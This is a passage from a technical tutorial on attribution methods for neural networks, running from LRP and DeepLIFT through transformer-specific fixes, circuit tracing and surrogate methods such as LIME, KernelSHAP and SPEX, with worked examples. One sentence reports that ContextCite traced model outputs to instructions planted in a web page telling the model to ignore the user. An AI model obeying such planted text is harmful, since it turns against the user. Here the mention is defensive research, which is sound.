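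| Rule | Share of the input contributing 5 | Share of the input contributing −4.99 | Share absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | −499 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.95 | −4.94 | 0.99 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

The epsilon rule keeps the shares bounded by absorbing some of the relevance, and a very large ε absorbs all of it. The alpha-beta rule prevents this loss by treating positive and negative evidence separately, and the user chooses how much the negative evidence counts. The gamma rule favours positive contributions more gradually. With γ at 0 it is the basic rule, and for non-negative inputs it approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 as γ grows.

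Each setting produces a different heatmap of the same prediction, so anyone who reports an LRP explanation has to report the rule too, and often a separate rule for each type of layer.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues accepted that people had chosen these rules mainly by trial and looked for a derivation. They started from the Taylor expansion, taken at a root point x̃ where the score is zero instead of at the input itself:

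R_p = (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) × (x_p − x̃_p)

If f detects buildings, a good root point is the same photograph with only the building blurred out. For a deep network, searching for such a point is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues warn that the search can also end at an image that looks the same to a person as the original photograph, which makes the explanation uninformative.

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time. Consider a ReLU neuron whose relevance equals its activation, R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j). Its root points lie where the sum is zero, and one can write them down directly. If the inputs can take any value, the nearest root is

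x̃_i = x_i − (w_ij / Σ_k w_kj²) × z_j

Putting this into the expansion gives each input the share w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj², which Montavon and colleagues call the w² rule. The inputs to a hidden layer are usually outputs of ReLUs and so cannot be negative, and the nearest root may break that limit. One can instead shrink all the inputs with positive weights by the same fraction t until the sum reaches zero. The fraction is t = z_j / Σ_k x_k·w_kj⁺, and each input's share becomes

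x_i·w_ij⁺ / Σ_k x_k·w_kj⁺

This is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. A third choice of root, which keeps every pixel between its darkest and brightest permitted values, yields a rule for the input layer. All three rules conserve relevance and never make it negative.

To test the rules, Montavon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on pairs of handwritten digits to output 100 if one of the digits was 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Squared gradients assigned considerable relevance to the empty border of the image, and a Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large part of the score. The deep Taylor rules conserved the score, as the theory predicts.

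However, the derivation requires biases of zero or less, which Montavon and colleagues enforced during training. Without that constraint, a neuron may have no root where the derivation needs one. Both biases in the example network are 1, and the setting α = 1, β = 0 gives the inputs no relevance even at (0.3, 0.2), where the basic rule works. In deeper networks, one must also assume or learn how a neuron's relevance depends on the layer below, because relevance no longer equals activation. The derivation justifies only one setting of the alpha-beta rule, although *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) has since derived the whole family from a two-player game.

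### DeepLIFT: dividing a difference

Deep Taylor decomposition gives every neuron its own root point, whereas DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares every neuron with its value on one baseline input chosen by the user. DeepLIFT takes the output minus the baseline output and divides this difference among the inputs, as completeness requires. A bias has the same value in both runs, so it cancels out and receives no share of the difference.

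For each neuron, let Δ be its value at the input minus its value at the baseline. DeepLIFT then uses multipliers, which play the part of slopes. The multiplier from x to y is the contribution of Δx to Δy, divided by Δx. Through a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight. Through an activation function, the rescale rule sets it to

m = Δy / Δx

This is the slope of the straight line between the two points on the activation function's curve. Where Δx is close to zero, the ordinary derivative replaces the ratio. As with derivatives, we multiply along each route from the output to the input and add the results. The calculation needs one forward pass for the baseline, one for the input, and one backward pass.

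| Quantity | At the baseline (0, 0) | At the input (2, 1) | Difference Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| f = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier through the ReLU is (−1)/(−3) = 1/3, whereas the gradient there was 0. The multipliers from each input to z and from h to f are all −1, so each input has an overall multiplier of 1/3. Multiplying by the distances 2 and 1 gives contributions of 2/3 and 1/3.

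With a single hidden ReLU unit, Integrated Gradients must agree with DeepLIFT, though it uses many backward passes. This is because the average slope of a ReLU along a straight line is its total rise divided by the total distance. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT computes this ratio for each unit separately, and the results can differ.

DeepLIFT also avoids a sudden jump in the scores that gradient times input assigns. A ReLU with a bias of −10 switches on when its input x passes 10. Just below that threshold, gradient times input assigns 0 to both x and the bias. Just above it, the output is still close to zero, but x gets slightly more than 10 and the bias gets −10. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT assigns x only the small amount by which it exceeds 10.

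The rescale rule can also miss an input's influence on the output. Suppose a network computes the smaller of two inputs, i1 and i2, as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). With a baseline of zero and i1 larger than i2, the contribution of i1 through the direct connection cancels its contribution through the ReLU. The rule then gives all the credit to i2, although the output depends on both inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately to reveal such dependencies.

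### Why transformers break conservation

All these rules assume that a layer is a weighted sum followed by a function of one number. Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, contain layers that don't fit this form. In an attention layer, each token gets a weighted average of other tokens' value vectors. The weights come from a softmax over match scores, each the product of the receiving token's query vector and another token's key vector. So the layer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Normalisation layers divide a vector by its own standard deviation, and gated layers multiply one signal by another.

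Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analysed what happens when gradient times input passes through such layers. The relevance that arrives at a layer's inputs is Σ_i x_i·∂f/∂x_i. This sum measures how f would respond if all those inputs grew by the same small percentage. For a weighted sum without a bias, the layer's output grows by that percentage too, and relevance is conserved. Two kinds of operation behave differently:

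- In a product u·v, a 1% increase in both factors raises the result by about 2%. Each factor receives the full relevance of the product, so the total doubles.
- In a normalisation layer, a 1% increase in every input also raises the standard deviation by 1%, and the output hardly changes. Almost no relevance gets through.

For the normalisation layer, Ali and colleagues derive

Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) × Σ_i R(y_i)

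Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero in the layer. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains. For attention, they found an extra term that depends on the covariance between the match scores and the token vectors. These are usually correlated because the scores are computed from the vectors. Some attention heads then count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

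Relevance also leaks through position information. To represent token order, many transformers add a position vector to each word's embedding before the first layer. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove that the relevances of the words alone can't add up to the score in such models, because part of the score belongs to the positions. They treat word and position as separate features and use the epsilon rule to divide the relevance of their sum between them.

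### Two repairs

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the troublesome terms as constants. Once the forward pass is over, each attention weight p_ij is a known number. If it stays fixed, the attention layer y_j = Σ_i x_i·p_ij is an ordinary weighted sum, and the basic rule applies:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i·p_ij / Σ_k x_k·p_kj) × R(y_j)

They do the same with the standard deviation in the normalisation layer. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Its drawback is that queries and keys receive no relevance, so the explanation shows which tokens supplied information but not what made the model attend to them.

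Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object to this omission and send relevance through the attention weights as well. They divide the relevance of the product between weights and values in half. The half that goes to the weights then passes through the softmax to the match scores:

R(q_i) = q_i × (R(s_i) − s_i × Σ_k R(s_k))

Here q_i is a match score and s_i is the attention weight it produces. The query and key then each receive half of the match score's relevance.

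Suppose an attention head draws on two tokens with match scores of 1.10 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and values of 4 and 0. The head's output, and its relevance, is 0.75 × 4 = 3. CP-LRP sends all 3 to the first token's value. AttnLRP sends 1.5 to that value and 1.5 to the first attention weight. Of the weight's 1.5, 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41 reaches the match score and is then split between the query and key, while the softmax absorbs the remaining 1.09.

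So AttnLRP covers more of the computation but conserves less of the score. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by arguing that a softmax has a built-in bias. When all N match scores are zero, it still outputs 1/N for each token, and no input is responsible for that part. They add that most attempts to force exact conservation through the softmax can cause numerical instability. If both values in the example were 4, the match scores would get none of the output score, which is sensible because the head's output would be the same however its attention was divided.

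Achtibat and colleagues report that their method gives more faithful explanations of language and vision models than competing methods, including CP-LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) instead reports that CP-LRP agrees better than Achtibat and colleagues' method with the effect of removing tokens one at a time.

### Propagation as an ordinary backward pass

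Neither repair requires special propagation software. Ali and colleagues noticed that gradient times input produces the same results as their rules when certain terms are treated as constants. In the programming library PyTorch, calling `detach()` on a term makes it a constant for the standard backward pass, which then computes the required gradient. This works because holding the term constant makes the layer linear, and for a linear layer without a bias, gradient times input is the basic rule.

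| Layer | Computation | What changes in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | (x − mean) / standard deviation | The standard deviation is constant |
| Smooth activation, such as GELU | x × Φ(x) | The factor Φ(x) is constant |
| Gate | u × v | Each factor gets half its usual gradient |
| Attention, CP-LRP | Σ weight × value | The weights are constant |
| Attention, AttnLRP | Σ weight × value | Weights and values each get half their usual gradient |

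AttnLRP needs no row for the softmax because its rule there is gradient times input, which the ordinary backward pass already computes. In code, then, the two repairs differ at attention in that the other one blocks the gradient at the attention weights, while AttnLRP halves it there and again at the query-key product.

The activation row was a later addition. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early transformer versions of LRP applied its rules only inside the attention blocks, leaving out the activation functions of the layers between them. All these rules fit one formula, which *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes as

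R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃f(x)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and ∇̃ is the gradient with some local derivatives changed. An explanation therefore costs about as much as a plain gradient. The programmer still has to find the right places to intervene in each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automates this by applying LRP to the graph of elementary operations that such libraries record during the forward pass.

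The shared formula also shows that, for transformers, a propagation method often differs from a gradient method in practice by only a few edited derivatives. Each edit needs to be justified, because the edited gradient is no longer the slope of the function the network computes.

### Relevance inside the network

Relevance passes through every hidden unit on its way to the input, and people can read it there too. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) restrict the backward pass to chosen channels of an image network, since a channel often responds to a recognisable pattern. When a network classified a photograph as a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the head. The restricted maps showed that one channel responded to red spots and another to black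 eyes, both at the head, while other channels responded to dots on the torso. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, which the ordinary heatmap did not reveal.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use relevance inside language models to improve attribution patching. Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the same formula but replaces the gradient with the LRP coefficient ρ, the factor that turns an activation into its relevance:

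estimated effect of n = (n(variant) − n(original))ᵀ × ρ

RelP needs the same amount of computation as attribution patching. To test it, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary", and a variant with the two names swapped. They computed the true effects with activation patching and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with them. They compared the methods on attention outputs, the outputs of the MLPs (the layers between attention layers), and the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

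| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching / RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching / RelP | Residual stream: attribution patching / RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
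| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006, while RelP reached 0.956. RelP did better in every comparison except the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so their only changes in the GPT-2 models were to hold the normalisation denominators and the activation factors constant. This suggests that much of attribution patching's error came from those two terms.

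The correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. One model can't establish a trend, but this result is a reason for caution about larger ones. Even when the correlation is high, the sizes of the estimates may be wrong, because correlation only measures whether they rise and fall with the true effects. RelP also doesn't solve saturation. In the example network, a ReLU switched off at (2, 1) has an activation factor of 0, so RelP estimates no effect for z, as attribution patching did.

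In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activations with a small number of active, often interpretable units. They scored a set of features by how much of its performance the model kept when they replaced everything outside the set with its average value. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, and the sets chosen by RelP scored about as well as those chosen by Integrated Gradients with ten steps.

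The same coefficients now help people choose where to intervene in a model. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word, by adjusting a few neurons. They ranked neurons in the attention heads by the LRP-modified gradient times the difference in activation between prompts with and without worked examples. Adjusting between 1 and 64 neurons was typically enough across 12 tasks and three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. But the ranking was only the starting point for a search that tested and revised the interventions. Adjusting some of the 16 highest-ranked neurons for English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 made the correct word less likely.

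### Freezing a model for one prompt

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic took the idea of constants further to trace how one internal feature of a language model influences another on a particular prompt. MLPs are poorly suited to this because their neurons are hard to interpret and their activation functions make influence depend on everything else in the layer. So the researchers trained a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are mostly inactive on any given token and often have a recognisable meaning. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

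The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly, and its errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder, fix the attention weights and normalisation denominators at the values the original model computed for that prompt, and add a constant to each transcoder output to make up the difference from the original MLP output. On that prompt, the replacement model then matches the original model's activations and output exactly.

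With these terms frozen, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the earlier features' activations, the token embeddings and the correction terms, plus a bias. The direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times the weight between them. A backward pass that treats the frozen terms as constants computes these weights. The resulting graph divides each feature's input among its sources, much as LRP divides a neuron's relevance.

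The exact match holds only for that prompt. A different prompt would change the attention weights and corrections, so the graph can't by itself predict what the model would do. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph. The graph can show that a head carried information from one token to another, but because attention is frozen, as in CP-LRP, it can't show why the head attended to that token, even when that is the important step. The correction terms have no interpretation, and they can carry much of the influence on a prompt that the transcoder imitates badly.

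## The surrogate view: a simple model fitted to the network's answers

On the surrogate view, an explanation is a substitute model that behaves like the network near one input and is simple enough for a person to read. The replacement model that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build for a prompt is also a substitute, but it imitates the network's internal computation, so building it requires the weights. Fitting a surrogate requires only queries, so the same procedure works for a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a service on someone else's computer. Apart from sampling error, the explanations also have implementation invariance, meaning that two models with the same output for every input get the same explanation.

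Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) set out this position in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). They accept that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful without describing the whole model, and ask only that it be faithful near the input. They also point out that nobody can take in a linear model with thousands of weights, so LIME limits how many an explanation may contain.

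### LIME step by step

1. Describe the input by features a person can recognise, whatever the network itself uses. For a text these are its words, and for an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Draw N random masks. A mask z′ has a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each one to remove. LIME picks at random how many features to keep, then which ones. It removes a word by deleting it and a superpixel by greying it out.
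3. Query the network on each altered input z and record the output f(z).
4. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance D from the original input x. The kernel width σ sets how quickly it falls, and so how large the neighbourhood is:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

5. Fit a linear model g(z′) = b + w_1·z′_1 + … + w_d·z′_d that uses at most K features, by making the weighted squared error as small as possible:

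Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

LIME chooses the K features using the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. The remaining weights w_i are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on Inception, an image network from Google, with a photograph of an acoustic guitar that the network labelled "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32. The ten superpixels with the largest weights showed that the fretboard led to the mistake. Explaining one prediction took around 10 minutes for this network and under 3 seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 queries.

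To check faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words an explanation should find. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. The approach of Baehrens and colleagues, which fits one surrogate to the whole classifier and takes the surrogate's gradient, found far fewer. Removing one word at a time did badly on the decision trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

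The choice of features limits what LIME can find. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. A linear surrogate will also fit badly where the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input. However, one can measure the error of the fit and report it with the explanation, which is an advantage over a gradient map.

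### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

The example network has only two features, so one can query all four masks. The table below shows the network's output for each mask at the input (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The last two columns show the fitted surrogate's predictions under two sets of weights.

| Mask | Altered input | Output | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, weights falling with distance |
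|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, w_1 is the average output when x1 is present minus the average when it is absent, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. By symmetry, w_2 is also 0.5, and the constant b is 0.25. If the full input instead has a weight of 1, each single-feature mask 0.5 and the empty mask 0.1, both attributions fall to 0.2 and b rises to 0.67. As the weight of the empty mask approaches zero, so do the attributions, because all the remaining outputs are 1.

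These answers all come from the same network, but they are fitted over different neighbourhoods. A narrow neighbourhood contains mostly inputs at which the output has levelled off, while a wide one also includes the case where both features are missing. Each surrogate is the best linear fit in its own neighbourhood, so an attribution of 0.2 means little without the kernel that produced it.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what the kernel does in general in *Explaining the Explainer*. They studied the version of LIME for tables of numbers, which first cuts the range of each column into bins, usually four with equal shares of the training data. The interpretable feature is then whether an altered value falls in the same bin as the original. For a linear model with slope a_j in column j and normally distributed samples, their formula for the coefficient that LIME approaches with many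 queries amounts to

w_j = a_j × (weighted mean of x_j inside the bin − weighted mean of x_j outside it)

A column the model ignores has a slope of zero, so it correctly gets a coefficient of zero. But a column the model uses also gets zero if the two means are equal, and the kernel width affects both means. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with the model 10x1 − 10x2 and eight unused columns. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave x1 and x2 coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, x2 dropped out of the explanation. They found no principled way to choose the width and advised against reading much into the exact sizes of the coefficients.

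Linear models are the easiest case for LIME, and it can do worse on others. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a later paper by the same two researchers, shows that LIME produces misleading artefacts for models that, like decision trees, divide the input space into regions with constant outputs.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed to settle the choice of kernel with axioms in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They start from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Features join one at a time in some order, and each receives the change in output it causes on joining. A feature's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. For M features this gives

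φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all groups of features without i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

In the example, if x1 joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 joins first, it adds the 1 and x1 adds nothing. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5, whereas Integrated Gradients gave (2/3, 1/3) for the same input and baseline. Shapley values depend only on the outputs when each feature is fully present or fully absent. Here either feature alone raises the output to 1, so the values 2 and 1 make no difference.

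Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations of the form b + Σ w_i·z′_i, only Shapley values have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the surrogate's output equals the network's at the input being explained.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

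LIME with its usual kernels violates local accuracy, consistency or both. In the table above, both surrogates overshoot the output of 1 at the full input. As with Integrated Gradients, the uniqueness result holds only if one accepts the axioms. It also leaves open how to compute v(S), since most networks cannot run with features missing.

Computing Shapley values directly takes up to 2^M outputs. Lundberg and Lee's method KernelSHAP obtains them from LIME's regression instead, with no penalty on the weights and with this kernel for a mask that keeps k of the M features:

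π(k) = (M − 1) / (C(M, k) × k × (M − k))

C(M, k) is the number of masks of that size. The kernel is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which forces the surrogate to match the network exactly at both. In the example, this fixes b at 0 and w_1 + w_2 at 1. The two single-feature masks have equal kernel weights and equal network outputs, so the best fit sets w_1 and w_2 to 0.5 each.

Collecting the terms of the Shapley formula group by group shows where the kernel comes from. In a feature's Shapley value, the output of a group of k features has weight 1/(k × C(M, k)) if the feature is in the group and −1/((M − k) × C(M, k)) if it is not. These weights differ by M/(C(M, k) × k × (M − k)), which is the kernel times a constant. In the regression, each group's output also raises its members' regression weights relative to those of the other features in proportion to the group's kernel value.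 Both calculations therefore give the same differences between features, and because they also give the same total, they give the same values.

This kernel is very different from LIME's. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature gets the same weight as a mask that keeps nine, and about 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. Because nearly empty inputs count as much as nearly complete ones, "local" no longer means close to the input.

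Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit themselves. In one story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned 5 dollars because its best score was 5. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that the division seems fair to people who already understand the model, but not that it correctly explains a network.

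### Anchors: a rule in place of weights

A list of weights does not tell the reader how far from the input it still applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin addressed this in 2018 with a method called Anchors, which returns a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that hold for the input and are enough to keep the network's label the same, almost regardless of the other features. For a review classified as positive, the rule might be that the words "not" and "bad" are both present. The probability that the label stays the same is the rule's precision:

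precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

The user sets a required precision, such as 95%. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It queries the network on random altered inputs that satisfy each candidate rule, and concentrates the queries on the candidates that look best. It accepts a rule once the samples show, at a chosen confidence level, that the rule's precision is high enough. Among the rules that qualify, it selects the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of altered inputs the rule applies to.

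In the example, if the label is "output 1" and the four masks are drawn equally often, the empty rule has a precision of 3/4. The rules "x1 is present" and "x2 is present" each have a precision of 1 and cover half the masks. Either rule shows that one feature is enough, which the weights (0.5, 0.5) do not show. But the method returns only one of these rules, so a reader could conclude that the other feature plays no part. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution of altered inputs that the user chose. For an input close to a boundary between labels, the rule may need so many conditions that it covers little besides the input itself.

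### Why repeated runs differ

With more than about 20 features, there are too many masks to query them all, so the explanation depends on which masks a run draws. If we draw ten masks for the example network at random with equal probability, the chance of missing the empty mask is (3/4)^10, or about 6%. In a run that misses it, every output is 1 and both features get 0, whereas a typical run gives them close to 0.5. KernelSHAP avoids this problem because it always includes the empty mask.

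The problem grows with redundancy. If twenty sentences in a document all state the same fact, a mask that keeps or drops each sentence with equal probability removes all twenty about once in a million draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME.

Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis of linear models provides some reassurance. The distance between a run's coefficients and their long-run values shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n queries, so the explanation settles down, although halving the error takes four times as many queries. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives long-run coefficients for text as well. How large n must be is less comforting. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's coefficients come within ε of their long-run values with high probability if n is of the order of

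ε^(−2) × d^5 × 2^(4d) × e^(4/σ²)

for d features. Each additional feature multiplies this number by at least 16. The theorem gives a number that is enough, and far fewer queries may do in practice. It does show why narrow kernels are risky, since σ appears in the exponent. A random mask removes about half the features, so under a narrow kernel nearly all the queries have almost no weight, and a few masks decide the result.

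Shapley values have a much better guarantee. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) proves that a number of queries nearly proportional to the number of features is enough to estimate values that fit the regression almost as well as the exact ones. The method chooses each mask's size uniformly at random, then chooses a random mask of that size. If it sampled uniformly from all masks instead, most queries would go to masks that keep about half the features, because these vastly outnumber the rest.

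Lundberg and Lee compared the methods on two decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times at each number of queries. KernelSHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer queries than averaging over random orders. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values. More queries remove the scatter between runs but not a difference that comes from the kernel.

### Sentences as features

A language model's prompt can have thousands of tokens, and each query may be slow or cost money. Larger features can help. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences as features, tracing a statement in a model's answer to sentences in the documents it was given. The method removes sentences at random, half of them on average, and computes how probable the original statement still is. Each query takes a single forward pass because the model does not have to write a new answer.

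The surrogate is linear and predicts log(p/(1 − p)) instead of the probability p, because a linear model is better suited to a quantity with no upper or lower limit. All masks have equal weight in the fit. Most of the saving in queries comes from the Lasso. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 queries were enough to fit weights for 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 numbers, but the Lasso favours solutions in which most weights are zero, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that typically only a handful of sentences affect a given statement. In this case two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

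They tested the method on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples of each and two small open models. With 32 queries, it matched or beat alternatives such as gradient size, attention weights and removing one sentence at a time at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the statement's probability. Attention weights came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. The method also found planted instructions, such as an instruction in a web page to ignore the user, and ranked the planted text as the top source more than 95% of the time.

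These attributions identify what caused a statement, which may differ from what supports it. If a model misinterprets a sentence and generates a false statement as a result, ContextCite should identify that sentence, while a search for supporting evidence would find nothing. The method requires grey-box access, meaning that the user can obtain the probability the model assigns to a given text. If a service returns only text, the user can score the answers as right or wrong, or explain a smaller open model in place of the closed one.

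### When features work together

A linear surrogate gives each feature one weight, regardless of which other features are present. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one weight per word assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". But removing only "never" makes the review negative, because the sentiment depends on the combination of the two words.

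The example network has an interaction as well. Together, x1 and x2 raise the output by 1, while separately they raise it by 1 each, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A surrogate with this extra term,

g(z′) = z′_1 + z′_2 − z′_1·z′_2

reproduces all four outputs exactly. One can measure how much a surrogate without the term misses by its R², the share of the variation in outputs across random masks that it predicts:

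R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − mean of f)²

The equal-weight surrogate from the table has an R² of 2/3. KernelSHAP's surrogate has the same weights of 0.5, but its constant must be 0, which lowers its R² to 1/3. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, SHAP values had an R² below zero on long texts, so they predicted the outputs worse than a constant would. Shapley values can still divide one output fairly, but they are poor predictors of the model's output when half the text is removed.

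The difficulty with interactions is their number. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and over 75 million groups of five, and methods that consider every group stop being practical at around 20 features. SPEX avoids the enumeration by assuming that only a few groups matter. It writes the output for a mask m as

f(m) = Σ_k (−1)^⟨m, k⟩ × F(k)

Here k stands for a group of features, ⟨m, k⟩ is the number of those features that the mask m keeps, and F(k) is the group's coefficient. SPEX queries sets of masks structured so that the coefficients combine into a few hundred sums. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient. To find which group that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the queries with certain mask entries flipped. Each flip pattern either reverses the coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on the features in the group, so the sequence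 of signs identifies the group. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy lines, and the small coefficients act as the noise.

This works for inputs of up to about 1,000 features. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX predicted outputs on random masks up to 20% better than methods with one weight per feature. In a case study, they changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and asked GPT-4o mini whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed this error to the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which is consistent with the model answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

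On questions that require several documents, the interactions SPEX found often matched the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked sentences without recording any relations between them, so their labels cannot confirm that the sentences interact as SPEX reports. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

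SPEX also needs many queries, roughly 20,000 for 100 features. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this about tenfold by using the fact that important interactions tend to contain smaller important ones. In two tasks, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest. Decision trees learn such patterns easily because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore queries the model on random masks, fits a series of small trees to the outputs, each correcting the errors of those before it, and computes the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit.

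Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n·log2(n) queries for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for a document of 100 sentences. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than the Lasso. The Lasso stopped improving as queries increased, which suggests that it was missing interactions. By the same measure, SPEX needed many queries just to match the Lasso. A successor, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), computes Shapley-style interactions directly from the trees, without the conversion through F(k).

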